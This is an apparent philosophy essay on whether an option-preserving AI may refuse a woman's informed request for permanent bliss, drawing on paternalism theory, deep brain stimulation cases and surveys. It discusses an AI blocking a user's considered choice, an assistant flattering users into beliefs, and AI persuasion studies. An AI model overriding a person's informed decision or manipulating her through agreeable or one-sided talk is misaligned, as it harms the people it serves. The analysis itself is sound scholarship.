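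Feinberg's absolute rule applies only to criminal law. He allows a government to tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking because, he says, taxes are far less coercive than criminal penalties. An AI that blocks the woman is not passing a criminal law, but it coerces her more effectively than a law would, because she could break a law and take the punishment but may have no way past the AI. So his reason for singling out criminal law applies at least as strongly to blocking her. He does require a choice to be more fully voluntary as the harm becomes larger and harder to reverse, so the choice of permanent bliss would have to meet his strictest standard, which it is assumed to do in the standard case.

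Arneson has changed sides since 1980, when, he now says, he defended something close to an absolute ban on paternalism "not very consistently or successfully". He now argues that no right is absolute. A man has a right not to be shot, but if he is already falling to his death from a tall building, the bullet shortens his life by only a second or two. Similarly, an interference can be so slight, and the good it protects so large, that insisting on the right would be fanatical. This argument works well for requiring seat belts, but it gives weaker support for blocking the woman's choice, because that would overrule her decision about the rest of her life.

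Arneson's other main objection is the case of the Pouting Young Adult. Tom is disappointed, perhaps because someone else has adopted the rabbit he wanted from an animal shelter. He isn't mentally ill, and he knows he would get over it, but he wants to kill himself to express how he feels. Feinberg's principle implies that Tom has a right to do so and that the law must not stop people from helping him. Arneson finds this incredible. He thinks each person holds her life in trust and has a duty to make something worthwhile of it, for herself or for others. The duty would bind even Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, and coercion may be justified if someone fails in it badly enough.

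Whether the woman would fail in this duty depends on what makes a life worthwhile. If intense and lasting pleasure is a great good, she provides for herself very well, unlike Tom, who gets nothing. If a worthwhile life must contain achievement or self-direction, she gives up most of it. Arneson leans towards the latter view, since he thinks autonomy is a key part of a person's good. But he also thinks the value of rational agency is finite, so he would have to weigh it against the pleasure. An AI that maximises the power metric cannot weigh the two, because its calculation leaves out the intensity of the pleasure.

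### The parallel with assisted dying

The same dispute arises in medicine, where some defenders of assisted dying appeal to the patient's freedom to decide. Richard Doerflinger, whose 1989 argument Sneddon examines, thinks this appeal is self-defeating. He argues that death ends a person's freedom, so anyone who values freedom should limit the free acts that destroy it, as society does when it prevents people from selling themselves into slavery. He anticipates the objection that a dead person is not unfree because she no longer exists. He replies that calling a slave worse off than a corpse ranks a little freedom below none, which is a strange position for a champion of free choice. Daniel Callahan also uses the example of slavery, but he thinks the wrong lies in one person giving over "his life and fate to another".

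Permanent bliss resembles slavery in some ways and death in others:

| | Lifelong slavery | Assisted death | Permanent bliss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone else gain the power to command her? | Yes | No | No |
| Must others use force if she changes her mind afterwards? | Yes | No, she cannot | No, she cannot |
| Does she keep any choices? | A few | None | None |
| Does her welfare continue? | Yes, probably at a low level | No | Yes, as intense pleasure |

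Callahan's objection does not fit the woman's case well. She would depend on other people to feed her and maintain the equipment, but so does a patient in a nursing home, who has not given her fate to a master. Sneddon thinks slavery is wrong because it violates justice and autonomy, not freedom as such. A slave has a lower standing than other people although nothing about him justifies the difference. Neither death nor bliss places the woman beneath anyone in this way, so the comparison with slavery alone cannot condemn either. Sneddon concludes that Doerflinger's position must be abandoned entirely.

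If freedom is still what matters, Doerflinger's argument applies fully to bliss, and the reply about non-existence cannot be used, because the woman goes on existing without any freedom. By this standard, bliss is no better than death and may be worse. If her welfare is what matters, bliss is much better than death, because she keeps something good. The power metric gives a result consistent with Doerflinger's argument. Under the rule used in the standard case, being dead would count as one goal attained, so death would score 0 bits, the same as bliss.

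Assisted dying also has a defence that does not rely on freedom. Immanuel Kant held that suicide to escape pain is always wrong, because it exchanges the capacity for rational agency, which has a value nothing else can match, for a mere benefit. Permanent bliss would be an especially pure example of that exchange. Arneson replies that rational agency is worth less as a person can do less with it. He imagines being near death, in severe pain that drugs cannot relieve, and able to do little except crossword puzzles, and argues that ending such a life can be perfectly reasonable. The metric partly reflects this, since a patient with few remaining options has less to lose. But it does not count pain, so an AI that maximised it over time would have a reason to keep her alive while she could still choose between two crosswords.

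This defence from mercy does not apply to the woman, who is healthy and has eight goals, but the defence from sovereignty does. Someone who thinks a healthy adult may get help to die, simply because it is her life, would need a special reason to deny her permanent bliss, which takes away no more freedom than death does and leaves her with pleasure.

### Whether the AI's refusal is paternalism

The arguments so far are about people who interfere because they think they know what is good for someone else. The AI that Heitzig and Potham describe makes no judgment about what is good for the woman. Whether its refusal is paternalism depends on the definition of paternalism, which philosophers also dispute.

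Gerald Dworkin's definition, as Pérez Salazar quotes it, says that X acts paternalistically towards Y if X does or omits something that interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, does so without Y's consent, and does so just because it will improve Y's welfare or in some way promote Y's "interests, values, or good". An AI that blocks the woman clearly meets the conditions about liberty and consent.

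The condition about motive is harder. The AI blocks her because the procedure would reduce the goals she can attain, and one could say that keeping them attainable is in her interest. Feinberg calls interests of this sort *welfare interests*. They are interests in things such as health, mental acuity and money, which people need for almost any plan of life. He allows that somebody with extremely unusual desires may have no stake in some of them. The woman is such a person, since after the procedure she will need her body to stay alive and very little else. So the AI may be protecting an interest that she doesn't have, although nearly everybody else does.

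Under Seana Shiffrin's definition, published in 2000, a paternalist substitutes their own judgement or agency for another person's, on a matter that is properly that person's to decide, because they think their own is better. The paternalist need not aim at the other person's good. If a friend cancels a woman's application for a dull job because he doubts that she can choose a career sensibly, he is a paternalist even if he does it for the sake of her future colleagues.

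The AI itself is hard to call paternalistic under Shiffrin's definition, because it does not compare its judgement with the woman's and find hers worse. It would block even the wisest person alive on the same grounds. But if its designers decided in advance that preserving people's options should override any considered choice to give them up, because people cannot be trusted with that choice, they put their own judgement in place of hers before they had heard of her.

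The designers might have had another reason to block her. They may trust people like her, but be unable to build an AI that respects real consent without creating one that might manufacture consent in others. Feinberg gives this kind of defence for a law requiring everyone in the woods during hunting season to wear bright red. The law restricts a few people who would knowingly take the risk, but its purpose is to protect those who would wander in without thinking. Arneson tests this defence by imagining that nobody is thoughtless any longer, and he finds that he still wants the law. Designers can similarly ask whether they would still want an AI to block her if it could recognise free consent without error. If they would, their reason is paternalistic after all.

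*Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* discusses Michael Cholbi's account of paternalism, which is close to Shiffrin's. He thinks paternalism is wrong because it intrudes on a person's rational agency in a way that implies she is inferior. He divides that agency into three powers: recognising which ends are worth choosing, selecting among them, and acting to achieve them. He considers interference with recognition the hardest to justify and interference with action the easiest. An AI that locked the clinic door would interfere only with the woman's action. One that quietly removed her desire for bliss would change what she sees as worth choosing, which Cholbi would regard as worse.

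The same paper questions this ranking. In its example, doctors want to give a Jehovah's Witness a blood transfusion that he refuses, though his life is not in danger. They could hypnotise him so that he never thinks about transfusions, or so that he cannot move. The paralysis seems more repellent to the author. Whichever is worse, if an AI only blocks people, the woman can still protest, and people who hear her can ask the designers to change the AI.

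Even if the AI's refusal is not paternalistic, it may be no easier to justify. Feinberg's idea of personal sovereignty rules out restricting a person's liberty for her own good, and also restricting it when this protects nobody's interests. A paternalist can at least tell the woman that he stopped her for her sake. If the designers say that the AI was not acting for her sake, and no one else was at risk, they have to explain why it should keep her options open at all.

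### Refusal by the only supplier

Dworkin's definition of paternalism covers omissions, so an AI could be paternalistic toward the woman just by refusing to help her. But an omission counts only if it interferes with her liberty, and a refusal usually does not if somebody else is willing to help. If nobody else can provide the procedure, refusing has the same result as a ban.

*On Liberty* offers a partial guide in its discussion of alcohol. Mill says that a tax meant solely to make drink harder to get differs only in degree from a ban and needs the same justification. "Every increase of cost is a prohibition" to those who cannot pay the new price. He objects for the same reason to limiting the number of beer houses to reduce temptation. If an AI controls the only supply of permanent bliss and withholds it so that nobody will enter that state, the withholding has both the purpose and the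 effect of a ban. On Mill's reasoning, the AI's designers would need a justification strong enough for a ban.

Mill, however, was writing about a state that interferes with sales between willing buyers and willing sellers, and he did not say that a brewer must brew. Feinberg's sovereignty has the same limit, because a right against interference does not by itself include a right to assistance. The woman's consent means that a willing supplier does her no wrong, but it does not oblige an unwilling one to supply her.

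How the AI became the only supplier therefore matters. Suppose nobody had ever been able to produce permanent bliss, and the AI worked out how but declined to do it. The woman would have the same eight options as if the AI had never existed. Now suppose a clinic used to offer the procedure, and the AI drove it out of business by providing every other kind of medical care better and more cheaply. She had nine options before the AI arrived and has eight now. The AI has never touched her or the clinic's doctors, but it helped to cause her loss, and its refusal completes that loss. Its owners cannot excuse the refusal by saying that she is free to go elsewhere.

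A human supplier, such as a surgeon, can also refuse on grounds of conscience, or because she wants to spend her working life on something else. An AI of the kind Heitzig and Potham propose has no such plans to protect. Its owners may have moral objections to what they supply, and they have some claim to act on them. That claim weakens as people come to depend on the owners for something unavailable elsewhere, which is why many countries let a doctor refuse to perform an abortion but expect a hospital to find one who will.

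## When a choice of permanent bliss is free and informed

A soft paternalist may stop the woman in the standard case only if her choice is uninformed or involuntary. The standard case assumes her choice is informed and voluntary, but a clinic or an AI with a real request would have to check. There might be some checks that no one could pass, and a paternalist who insisted on those would be banning permanent bliss while claiming only to protect people from mistakes.

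Doctors and philosophers word the requirements differently, but most versions include these four:

- *Competence*: she can understand the facts, see that they apply to her, reason about them and state a choice.
- *Information*: she knows what the procedure does, what she will lose, and how certain anyone is about either.
- *Absence of pressure*: nobody has threatened, deceived or manipulated her, and she is not escaping desperate circumstances.
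- *Stability over time*: she would choose the same thing on another day and in another mood.

Competence is probably the easiest condition to satisfy. A healthy adult who can consent to brain surgery can understand that permanent bliss means never doing anything else. Doctors usually examine competence more strictly when the stakes are higher, and Feinberg's sovereignty argument also implies a higher standard for irreversible choices. The main danger is that an examiner treats the request itself as a symptom and judges her incompetent because she made it. A fairer examiner could ask her to describe what she would give up, present the best argument against her choice and explain why it doesn't persuade her.

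### Whether she can know what bliss is like

Information is harder. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot assess some experiences before they have them. One of her examples is an offer to become a vampire. A person can read about vampires and question them, but she will not know what it is like to be one until she is one. The change would also alter her tastes, so that she might come to love drinking blood, which disgusts her now. Paul thinks that having a first child is similar. Her argument has four steps:

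1. To choose rationally in the ordinary way, a person compares how good each outcome would be for her.
2. How good some outcomes would be depends partly on what it is like to live through them.
3. She can find that out only by living through them.
4. So, before she chooses, she has no value to enter for them in the comparison.

If this is right, the woman could know every medical fact about permanent bliss and still be unable to weigh it against her eight goals.

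Paul suggests that people can instead choose by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. This approach suits parenthood better than bliss, because a new mother can reflect on what she has discovered and build on it, while the woman who chooses bliss will be unable to reflect on anything.

Elizabeth Harman argues in reply to Paul that someone can learn from others that having a child would be good for her, even if she cannot imagine what it will be like. Paul worries that a person who relies on such reports hands over a very personal decision to strangers. Permanent bliss raises a more practical problem because nobody comes back from it to report. Observers could study the brains and faces of people already in bliss, but could not ask those people how it compares with the lives they left.

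Richard Pettigrew replies that a person can treat an unknown value like any other uncertainty. Suppose the woman rates her present prospects at 100. She doesn't know what bliss would be worth to her, but she thinks 40, 120 and 500 are equally likely. The average is 220, so bliss looks like the better gamble. If she instead thought 40, 60 and 80 were equally likely, the average would be 60 and she should stay as she is. She can reason about the choice without knowing what bliss is like, though her answer depends heavily on numbers she has little evidence for.

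Pettigrew also holds that a person whose values will change should give some weight to the values of her later selves. This is a problem here because the woman in bliss will value only bliss, if she values anything. Giving that later self much weight would settle the question in favour of the procedure, even for someone who did not want it.

Another objection is that Paul's argument applies to too many choices to justify interference. People have children, emigrate and enter religious orders without knowing what their new lives will be like, and few soft paternalists would stop them. Soft paternalists ask only that a person has the facts a sensible chooser would want. But an emigrant who misjudges can adapt or go home, so it is reasonable to ask for more information before a choice that allows neither.

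Some of that information may come from a brief taste. In *deep brain stimulation*, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver current to a chosen part of the brain. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 people who had received this treatment. Seven had experienced unusually high mood and energy for about two days after a change of settings, usually an increase in voltage. Most of the seven enjoyed these periods and wished they had lasted longer, but two found their high spirits a bit "too much". People evidently differ in how they respond to such states, and each of the seven learned something about their own response that they could not have learned from written information.

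Two days of high spirits are still very different from decades of bliss. A short trial may also change the person who tries it. If the stimulation leaves her craving more, she will be better informed when she repeats her request but less free.

### Wanting bliss and liking it

The concern about craving draws on research by the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who distinguish *wanting*, the pull towards a reward, from *liking*, the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but experiments can change one without the other. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar, which gives a rough measure of liking. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the reward system, stop seeking food and will starve unless someone feeds them, but they still lick their lips at sugar. Mice bred to have too much dopamine work harder for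 a sweet reward but show no more sign of liking it.

An animal that presses a lever thousands of times to stimulate its brain may do so because the current makes it want to press, not because the current feels good. The same doubt applies to people. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes a case reported in the journal *Pain* in 1986. To relieve a middle-aged American woman's chronic pain, surgeons had placed an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and given her a device to control the stimulation. She found the stimulation erotic, turned it up almost to full power and spent whole days pressing the button. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected to wash and several times developed an irregular heartbeat. She also had an open sore on the finger she used to adjust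 the current. Her family pushed her to seek help.

She plainly felt pleasure, at least at first. No one can tell from her constant pressing how much pleasure she felt after a year. Finding out would require asking her, preferably at several settings of the device and with it out of her reach.

In the standard case, the bliss is pleasure by definition, so the woman will get what she wants. A real supplier could not assume this. A faulty procedure might leave her in a state of endless wanting, and an observer who checked only whether she tried to leave would think it had succeeded.

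Craving also weakens the safeguard of asking for confirmation. Heitzig and Potham's model of commands assumes that each mistake is a separate slip, like pressing the wrong button, but a craving produces the same answer every time. If ten people in a hundred ask for more stimulation because of a craving they would rather not have, all ten will confirm, however many times they are asked.

A strong desire isn't necessarily suspect. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review of the treatment's psychological effects, defines a person as acting autonomously if she identifies with her desire and that identification does not result mainly from an alienating influence. A smoker who longs for a cigarette but wishes he didn't is less autonomous than one who is glad to smoke. A woman who has thought about permanent bliss for years but never tried stimulation may identify with her wish completely, though she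 lacks first-hand information about what she is choosing. Someone who has had a month of stimulation has that information, but the current may have produced both her desire and her approval of it.

### A patient who asked for a happier setting

Doctors have already had to answer a much milder version of the woman's request. *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, a 2012 paper by the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and his colleagues Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, describes the case, and Nautilus retells it in detail. The patient was a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and an anxiety disorder. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system, had worked fairly well. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen to have their battery changed, Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10.

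| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the man smiled broadly and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts his ecstasy was almost out of control and his anxiety returned. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which would also spare the battery. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting. He said he felt fine but wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks.

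Synofzik refused. He told the man that permanent rapture might not be healthy, that a person should leave room for natural swings of mood, and that good events should be able to affect how he felt. In their article, he and his colleagues added that doctors have no duty to exceed a therapeutic level at a patient's request, just as heart patients do not set their own pacemakers. They did not object in principle to using stimulation to make people happier, but they thought there was too little evidence that people would benefit, and that the risks and cost were high. The system and the operation together cost $70,000 to $120,000, and the battery needs replacing every three to five years.

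The man gave in and went home on 3 volts. After a while he stopped coming to check-ups, and his doctors lost track of him.

The patient's request met the four conditions fairly well. He had experienced 4 volts, though only briefly. Nobody had pressed him, and a doctor could undo the change by turning the voltage down. His preference was less clearly stable, because he had agreed to 3 volts only the day before. One could also question his competence, since he had a serious anxiety disorder and was under stimulation when he asked, but Synofzik's reported reasons for declining do not depend on that. Synofzik declined to provide the setting but did nothing to prevent another doctor from providing it.

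Not all of his reasons would apply to permanent bliss supplied by a capable AI. The price might fall to almost nothing, and better research might settle whether the state is safe. The claim that doctors have no duty to assist would still excuse a doctor, but it does not justify stopping anyone else. His remaining reason is the view that a person is better off if his mood rises and falls with events. Using that view to override someone who knows the facts and disagrees would be hard paternalism. Frank makes a similar point against the pacemaker comparison, arguing that everyone is an expert on his own mood, while few patients understand how to regulate a heartbeat.

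The ratings support some caution about how much a person can predict. Someone who had tried 1, 2 and 4 volts would probably have expected 5 to be even better.

### How many people would choose it

If almost nobody would want permanent bliss after careful thought, a request for it might be a sign that something had gone wrong. The closest evidence comes from surveys about Robert Nozick's experience machine. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined that scientists could float a person in a tank and stimulate her brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She would choose her experiences before going in, and come out every two years to choose the next ones. While inside, she would think it was all real. Nozick expected readers to refuse, and took this as evidence that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

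Most people refuse the original experience machine offer. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 16% of the 79 people in Dan Weijers's 2014 study would plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 71% refused a shorter version by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018). When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gave the same kind of experience, about 53% accepted. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 13% said they would enter the machine and 77% said they would not. Carrier, a commentator who answered the survey's questions on his blog, considers that result largely useless because the philosophers may have pictured different machines.

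Other surveys suggest that much of the resistance is reluctance to leave a familiar life. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the usual question and asked 72 American students whether they would *leave* a machine they had been in all along. He told one group nothing about the life outside and gave each of the other two groups a different description of it. Weijers asked 82 people to advise a stranger, in a scenario designed so that neither life was the familiar one.

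| Question | People | Share favouring the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Would you plug into Nozick's machine? | 79 | 16% |
| Should Boris choose the machine life? | 82 | 54.5% |
| Would you stay in the machine, knowing nothing of life outside? | 24 | 46% |
| Would you stay if you were really a rich artist in Monaco? | 24 | 50% |
| Would you stay if you were really in a maximum-security prison? | 24 | 87% |

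Weijers made three changes to get from the first row to the second. Removing distracting details raised the share by 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger added 12, and making neither life the familiar one added another 12. De Brigard concludes that people refuse because of a bias towards the status quo, so their refusals are poor evidence that they value reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he also suggests aversion to risk as an explanation. But a preference for one's present life need not be a bias. In *Experience machine experiments*, Weijers (2018) discusses Basil Smith's suggestion that people may want to keep their existing relationships, which could be rational.

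None of these surveys included a question about permanent bliss, and the machine is a poor stand-in for it. The machine offers what feels like a full life, with friends and achievements, while bliss offers only the pleasure, so bliss should attract fewer people. But someone who refuses the machine because she would be deceived would not have that reason to refuse bliss. The surveys were also small (one student in a group of 24 is about four percentage points), and respondents didn't have to live with their answers, so we can't estimate from them how many people would withdraw from ordinary life for good. Still, a substantial minority, and sometimes a majority, chose good experiences over a real life in at least some versions of the question, which makes it hard to treat the preference as a symptom of illness.

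Nearly nine in ten students would stay in the machine if the alternative was a prison cell, which suggests that a bad alternative can pressure people into choosing bliss. Many people with bad prospects may likewise ask for bliss, more to escape those prospects than because they want bliss itself.

An option-preserving AI that weighs later power would gain little from better surveys. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a person would accept permanent bliss would be about six times too high for the AI in the earlier example to offer it.

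### Contentment after the choice

Letting a few volunteers enter permanent bliss and seeing whether they are glad they did would not show whether they had chosen well, because the bliss would make them content either way. Suppose a hundred people enter it, and it is the right choice for fifty of them and a terrible mistake for the others. All hundred would look equally happy, so an observer who studied one of them for a year would learn nothing about which group she belonged to.

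A hedonist, who thinks that pleasure is the only thing that makes a life good, can object that there is no such second group. If the people in bliss really feel wonderful, they chose well, and their contentment is enough evidence of that. This objection is consistent, but it relies on hedonism to interpret the evidence. Someone who thinks friendship or achievement also matters will reach a different conclusion from the same contentment, and more evidence of contentment won't settle the disagreement.

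An ordinary elevated mood can give people the confidence to trust it. Science News' *What's it like to live with deep brain stimulation for depression?* describes a patient called Jon who felt fantastic after his operation, was almost cocky, and did not believe he needed to work hard at rehabilitation. About six weeks after surgery his depression returned, and he went back to overeating, oversleeping and hiding from his family. His confidence had come from the same lift in mood that he was judging. Jon found this out because the mood passed, so someone in permanent bliss would never find it out about their own.

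The problem most affects the fourth condition, stability over time. Many legal and medical rules protect people by letting them change their minds. In *Second Thoughts* (1994), the philosopher Jennifer Radden discusses revoking decisions that a person has made over her own future. This question is familiar in psychiatry. A woman who has had several episodes of mania may sign a document while she is well, asking her doctors to treat her during the next one even if she objects. If she then objects, her doctors must decide whether her earlier instruction or her present refusal has authority. There are good arguments for following the instruction, since she was thinking more clearly when she gave it, and for respecting the refusal, since it is her later self who will receive the injection.

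Permanent bliss removes this conflict because after the procedure nobody exists who could revoke the woman's instruction. Her carers will never face the psychiatrist's dilemma. But her lack of second thoughts afterwards won't show that she would have had none without the procedure, so all the evidence that her choice is stable has to come from before it.

She may have held the same view for years, in good moods and bad, and through a change of job or the end of a relationship, which is some evidence that it is settled. A waiting period could test this further. She need only be as steady as people are about other serious decisions. Nobody can prove that she would never have changed her mind at seventy, but if a soft paternalist demanded such proof, nobody could validly consent to sterilisation either.

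### Wishes that an AI has helped to form

A wish can also be stable because something keeps renewing it. In the standard case, nobody pressed the woman to choose bliss, and the AI did not suggest it. Her choice would pass an ordinary test for coercion, but an AI that people talk to every day may influence them a good deal without suggesting or threatening anything.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which is made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. This is close to a list of ways a choice can fail to be informed and voluntary.

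Disempowerment as Sharma and colleagues define it is also very different from a loss of power on the human power metric. Their definition depends on whether a person sees clearly and acts on her own values, and they accept that adults sometimes hand authority to others voluntarily. If the woman understands what bliss is and authentically wants it, choosing it would not disempower her by their definition, although her power would fall from more than 3 bits to 0. If an AI flattered her into abandoning her wish, she would be disempowered even though she kept her 3 bits.

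Because transcripts seldom show what a user truly values, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for such harm. They had language models rate it in each conversation, from none to severe. About one in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of harm. Across all conversations, roughly one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of a mental health crisis.

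The users were usually active participants. In the most common pattern, a user stated a belief and asked for reassurance, the assistant agreed emphatically, and the user built on that agreement. A wish for permanent bliss could grow in the same way. A woman might mention that her goals feel pointless, and an agreeable assistant might call this a profound insight. After fifty such conversations, she could truthfully say that the idea was her own, even though the assistant had reinforced it each time.

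Her satisfaction with the conversations would not reveal the problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values. These users often expressed regret, sometimes about a message the assistant had drafted for them ("it wasn't me"). People who had been misled about the facts thus tended to approve of the conversations, and people who had acted against their own values realized it afterwards, but the woman in bliss could neither approve nor realize afterwards that she had acted wrongly.

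These findings are limited because users who rate a conversation are not typical, language models made the judgments, and the study did not track what users did later. It also could not show that the assistant caused the beliefs it agreed with.

Experiments give better evidence of cause. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.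 In another experiment, where people could give away part of a £1 bonus, the AI raised donations to a charity by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to a human's length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. These findings bear on the information condition as well as on pressure, because the woman may leave a long talk about bliss feeling well informed whether or not the AI was accurate, whichever side it took.

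An AI that knew her well might be even more persuasive, but the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychology worked significantly better and another in which personalisation had only small effects.

The influence of a single conversation mostly wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. A wish for bliss that lasts a year after the conversation in which it arose is less likely to be a product of that conversation. But opinions about British policy may fade faster than a wish about one's own life, and the woman may keep talking to the AI throughout the year.

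An AI could also influence her against choosing bliss. If it maximises her later options, it has a reason to talk her out of her request, and asking her to confirm the request gives it an opportunity. It could ask whether she is sure and list dozens of reasons to say no. If she then withdrew the request, her withdrawal would need the same scrutiny as a request that another AI had talked her into making.

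## How offering permanent bliss affects other people

Mill's objection to paternalism does not cover choices that harm others. If one person's permanent bliss makes someone else's life worse, a government or an AI could refuse to supply it without claiming to know what is good for the person asking. Offering bliss might even harm people who turn it down.

### People who decline the offer

Gerald Dworkin argues in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988) that being offered an option can leave a person worse off, even if she can say no. He rejects the usual assumption, set out in Pomona College's course notes *Dworkin on Choice*, that an option a person doesn't want leaves her no worse off and one she does want makes her better off. One of his examples is a night cashier who is glad that he can't open the shop's safe. If he could, robbers would have a reason to threaten him. With a gun to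 his head he would be right to open it, but he would still wish that he had never been able to.

Dworkin also gives the example of prenatal testing. Once parents can learn that a fetus has Down's syndrome and can end the pregnancy, having the child becomes their decision, and many people find that decision terrifying. A student in a Pomona College class on the example added that if people can hold parents responsible for having the child, society can more easily disown its own responsibility.

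David Velleman's *Against the Right to Die* (1992) applies this reasoning to euthanasia. Velleman assumes that patients never choose wrongly, so only those who would benefit from dying choose to die. He argues that the offer can still harm patients, because they can no longer stay alive by default. Similarly, someone who isn't invited to a dinner is absent by default, but once invited, she can be absent only by declining or not showing up. People normally take a patient's existence as given, but after a doctor has offered her death, they will see her staying alive as her choice and can ask her to justify it. If she is ill, dependent and expensive to look after, she may fail to convince them, and their company may be most of what she has left. She could then rationally choose to die, although she would have been best off if nobody had offered.

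The argument also applies to permanent bliss, where the pressure might be stronger. Relatives who would be ashamed to suggest that a grieving widower should die could sincerely tell him that he need never be sad again. If a disabled woman complained about poor care, officials could answer that bliss was available and she had turned it down. But a person in bliss still needs care, so relatives who wanted to save money would gain less from bliss than from a death.

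Velleman denies that his argument is objectionably paternalistic. A paternalist withholds an option because people might use it badly, whereas Velleman would withhold this one because offering it harms them. He compares it to the option of duelling in a culture obsessed with honour. A man accepts a challenge because refusing would disgrace him, but if nobody could duel, there would be no disgrace in not duelling. An offer can harm people in this way without coercing them, so Velleman's argument could hold even if *An Institutional Right to Die Neither Coercive Nor Immoral* is right to dispute that a right to die coerces the dying.

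All this counts more clearly against offering bliss than against granting a request for it. The woman in the standard case asked without any prompting, but granting her request would show everyone else that they could have bliss by asking. For a similar reason, Velleman is uneasy about any law that explicitly permits euthanasia. He would rather let doctors use their judgement and have the authorities quietly decline to enforce the rules against it. An AI that millions of people use could hardly keep its practice quiet.

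Velleman also accepts that rights can override his argument. Patients may refuse treatment that keeps them alive because they have a right not to be drugged or cut open against their will. Society has to tolerate whatever pressure this puts on other patients. He would say the same about euthanasia if he believed in a moral right to end one's life, but he doesn't. Someone who agrees with Feinberg that the woman's life belongs to her could therefore accept that the widower's burden is real but deny that it justifies keeping her from a willing supplier.

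Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, points out that Dworkin looked only for cases in which more choice is undesirable. Such cases don't show that a whole society would be better off with less choice. Psychologists have looked for a general harm from having too many options, but a review of 50 studies found an average effect of almost zero. Where a particular option does harm, Schmidt thinks a government should regulate that option, just as it can control cigarettes without cutting everyone's income to stop them buying cigarettes. This doesn't undermine Velleman's argument, because he objects to one option, not to choice in general.

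### What the power metric leaves out

Velleman says one can value a patient's autonomy either by respecting his capacity to decide or by treating his options as a good and trying to give him as many as possible. An option-preserving AI does the second, so Dworkin's and Velleman's examples are a problem for it in a way they are not for someone who merely respects people's decisions.

The human power metric can account for some cases in which having an option harms a person, because it depends on what other people will do. An AI that looked ahead and understood robbers would see that the cashier could lose later options by being able to open the safe.

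The widower's case is harder. Before the offer, he could spend his days gardening. Afterwards, he can garden only as a man who has turned down bliss. If the AI treats these as different goals, the second has replaced the first, and the exchange doesn't count as a loss because the metric is neutral between goals. He still has eight goals, plus bliss as a ninth.

The AI would register a loss only if the pressure made his goals harder to attain. With the exponent ζ at 2, the offer would lower his present power if his chance of attaining each of his original eight goals fell from certainty to below about 94%. If he still attains all the same goals but has to keep explaining himself to his family, the metric shows only an improvement.

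### Dependants, friends and colleagues

The woman in the standard case has no dependants, but many people who asked for bliss would. The American patient who spent her days stimulating her thalamus gives some idea of what their families might face. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* quotes a case report that she sometimes begged her relatives to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back after a short break. Permanent bliss would spare a family those scenes, but it would also end any hope that their relative might return to their old life.

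Ordinary ways of leaving already have limits, mostly to protect particular people to whom the person leaving owes something. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, but the United States refuses passports to parents who owe more than $2,500 in child support. The Catholic Church does not normally admit married people to religious orders, and its law forbids superiors to admit people with debts they cannot repay.

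The same reasons apply with more force to permanent bliss, because a father who emigrates can still send money and telephone his children, while a father in bliss cannot. Even so, his obligations would usually justify making him wait only until his children had grown up, rather than forbidding him from ever choosing bliss.

Friends have a weaker claim. No liberal country lets a man's friends stop him from emigrating, however much they will miss him, and parents can't forbid an adult daughter to become a nun. Partners in a joint project fall somewhere in between. If two women open a bakery together and one leaves, she may owe the other notice or compensation, but courts are very reluctant to order anyone to go on working. By analogy, the woman in the standard case might have to settle her affairs before entering permanent bliss, but her friends' grief would not entitle them to stop her.

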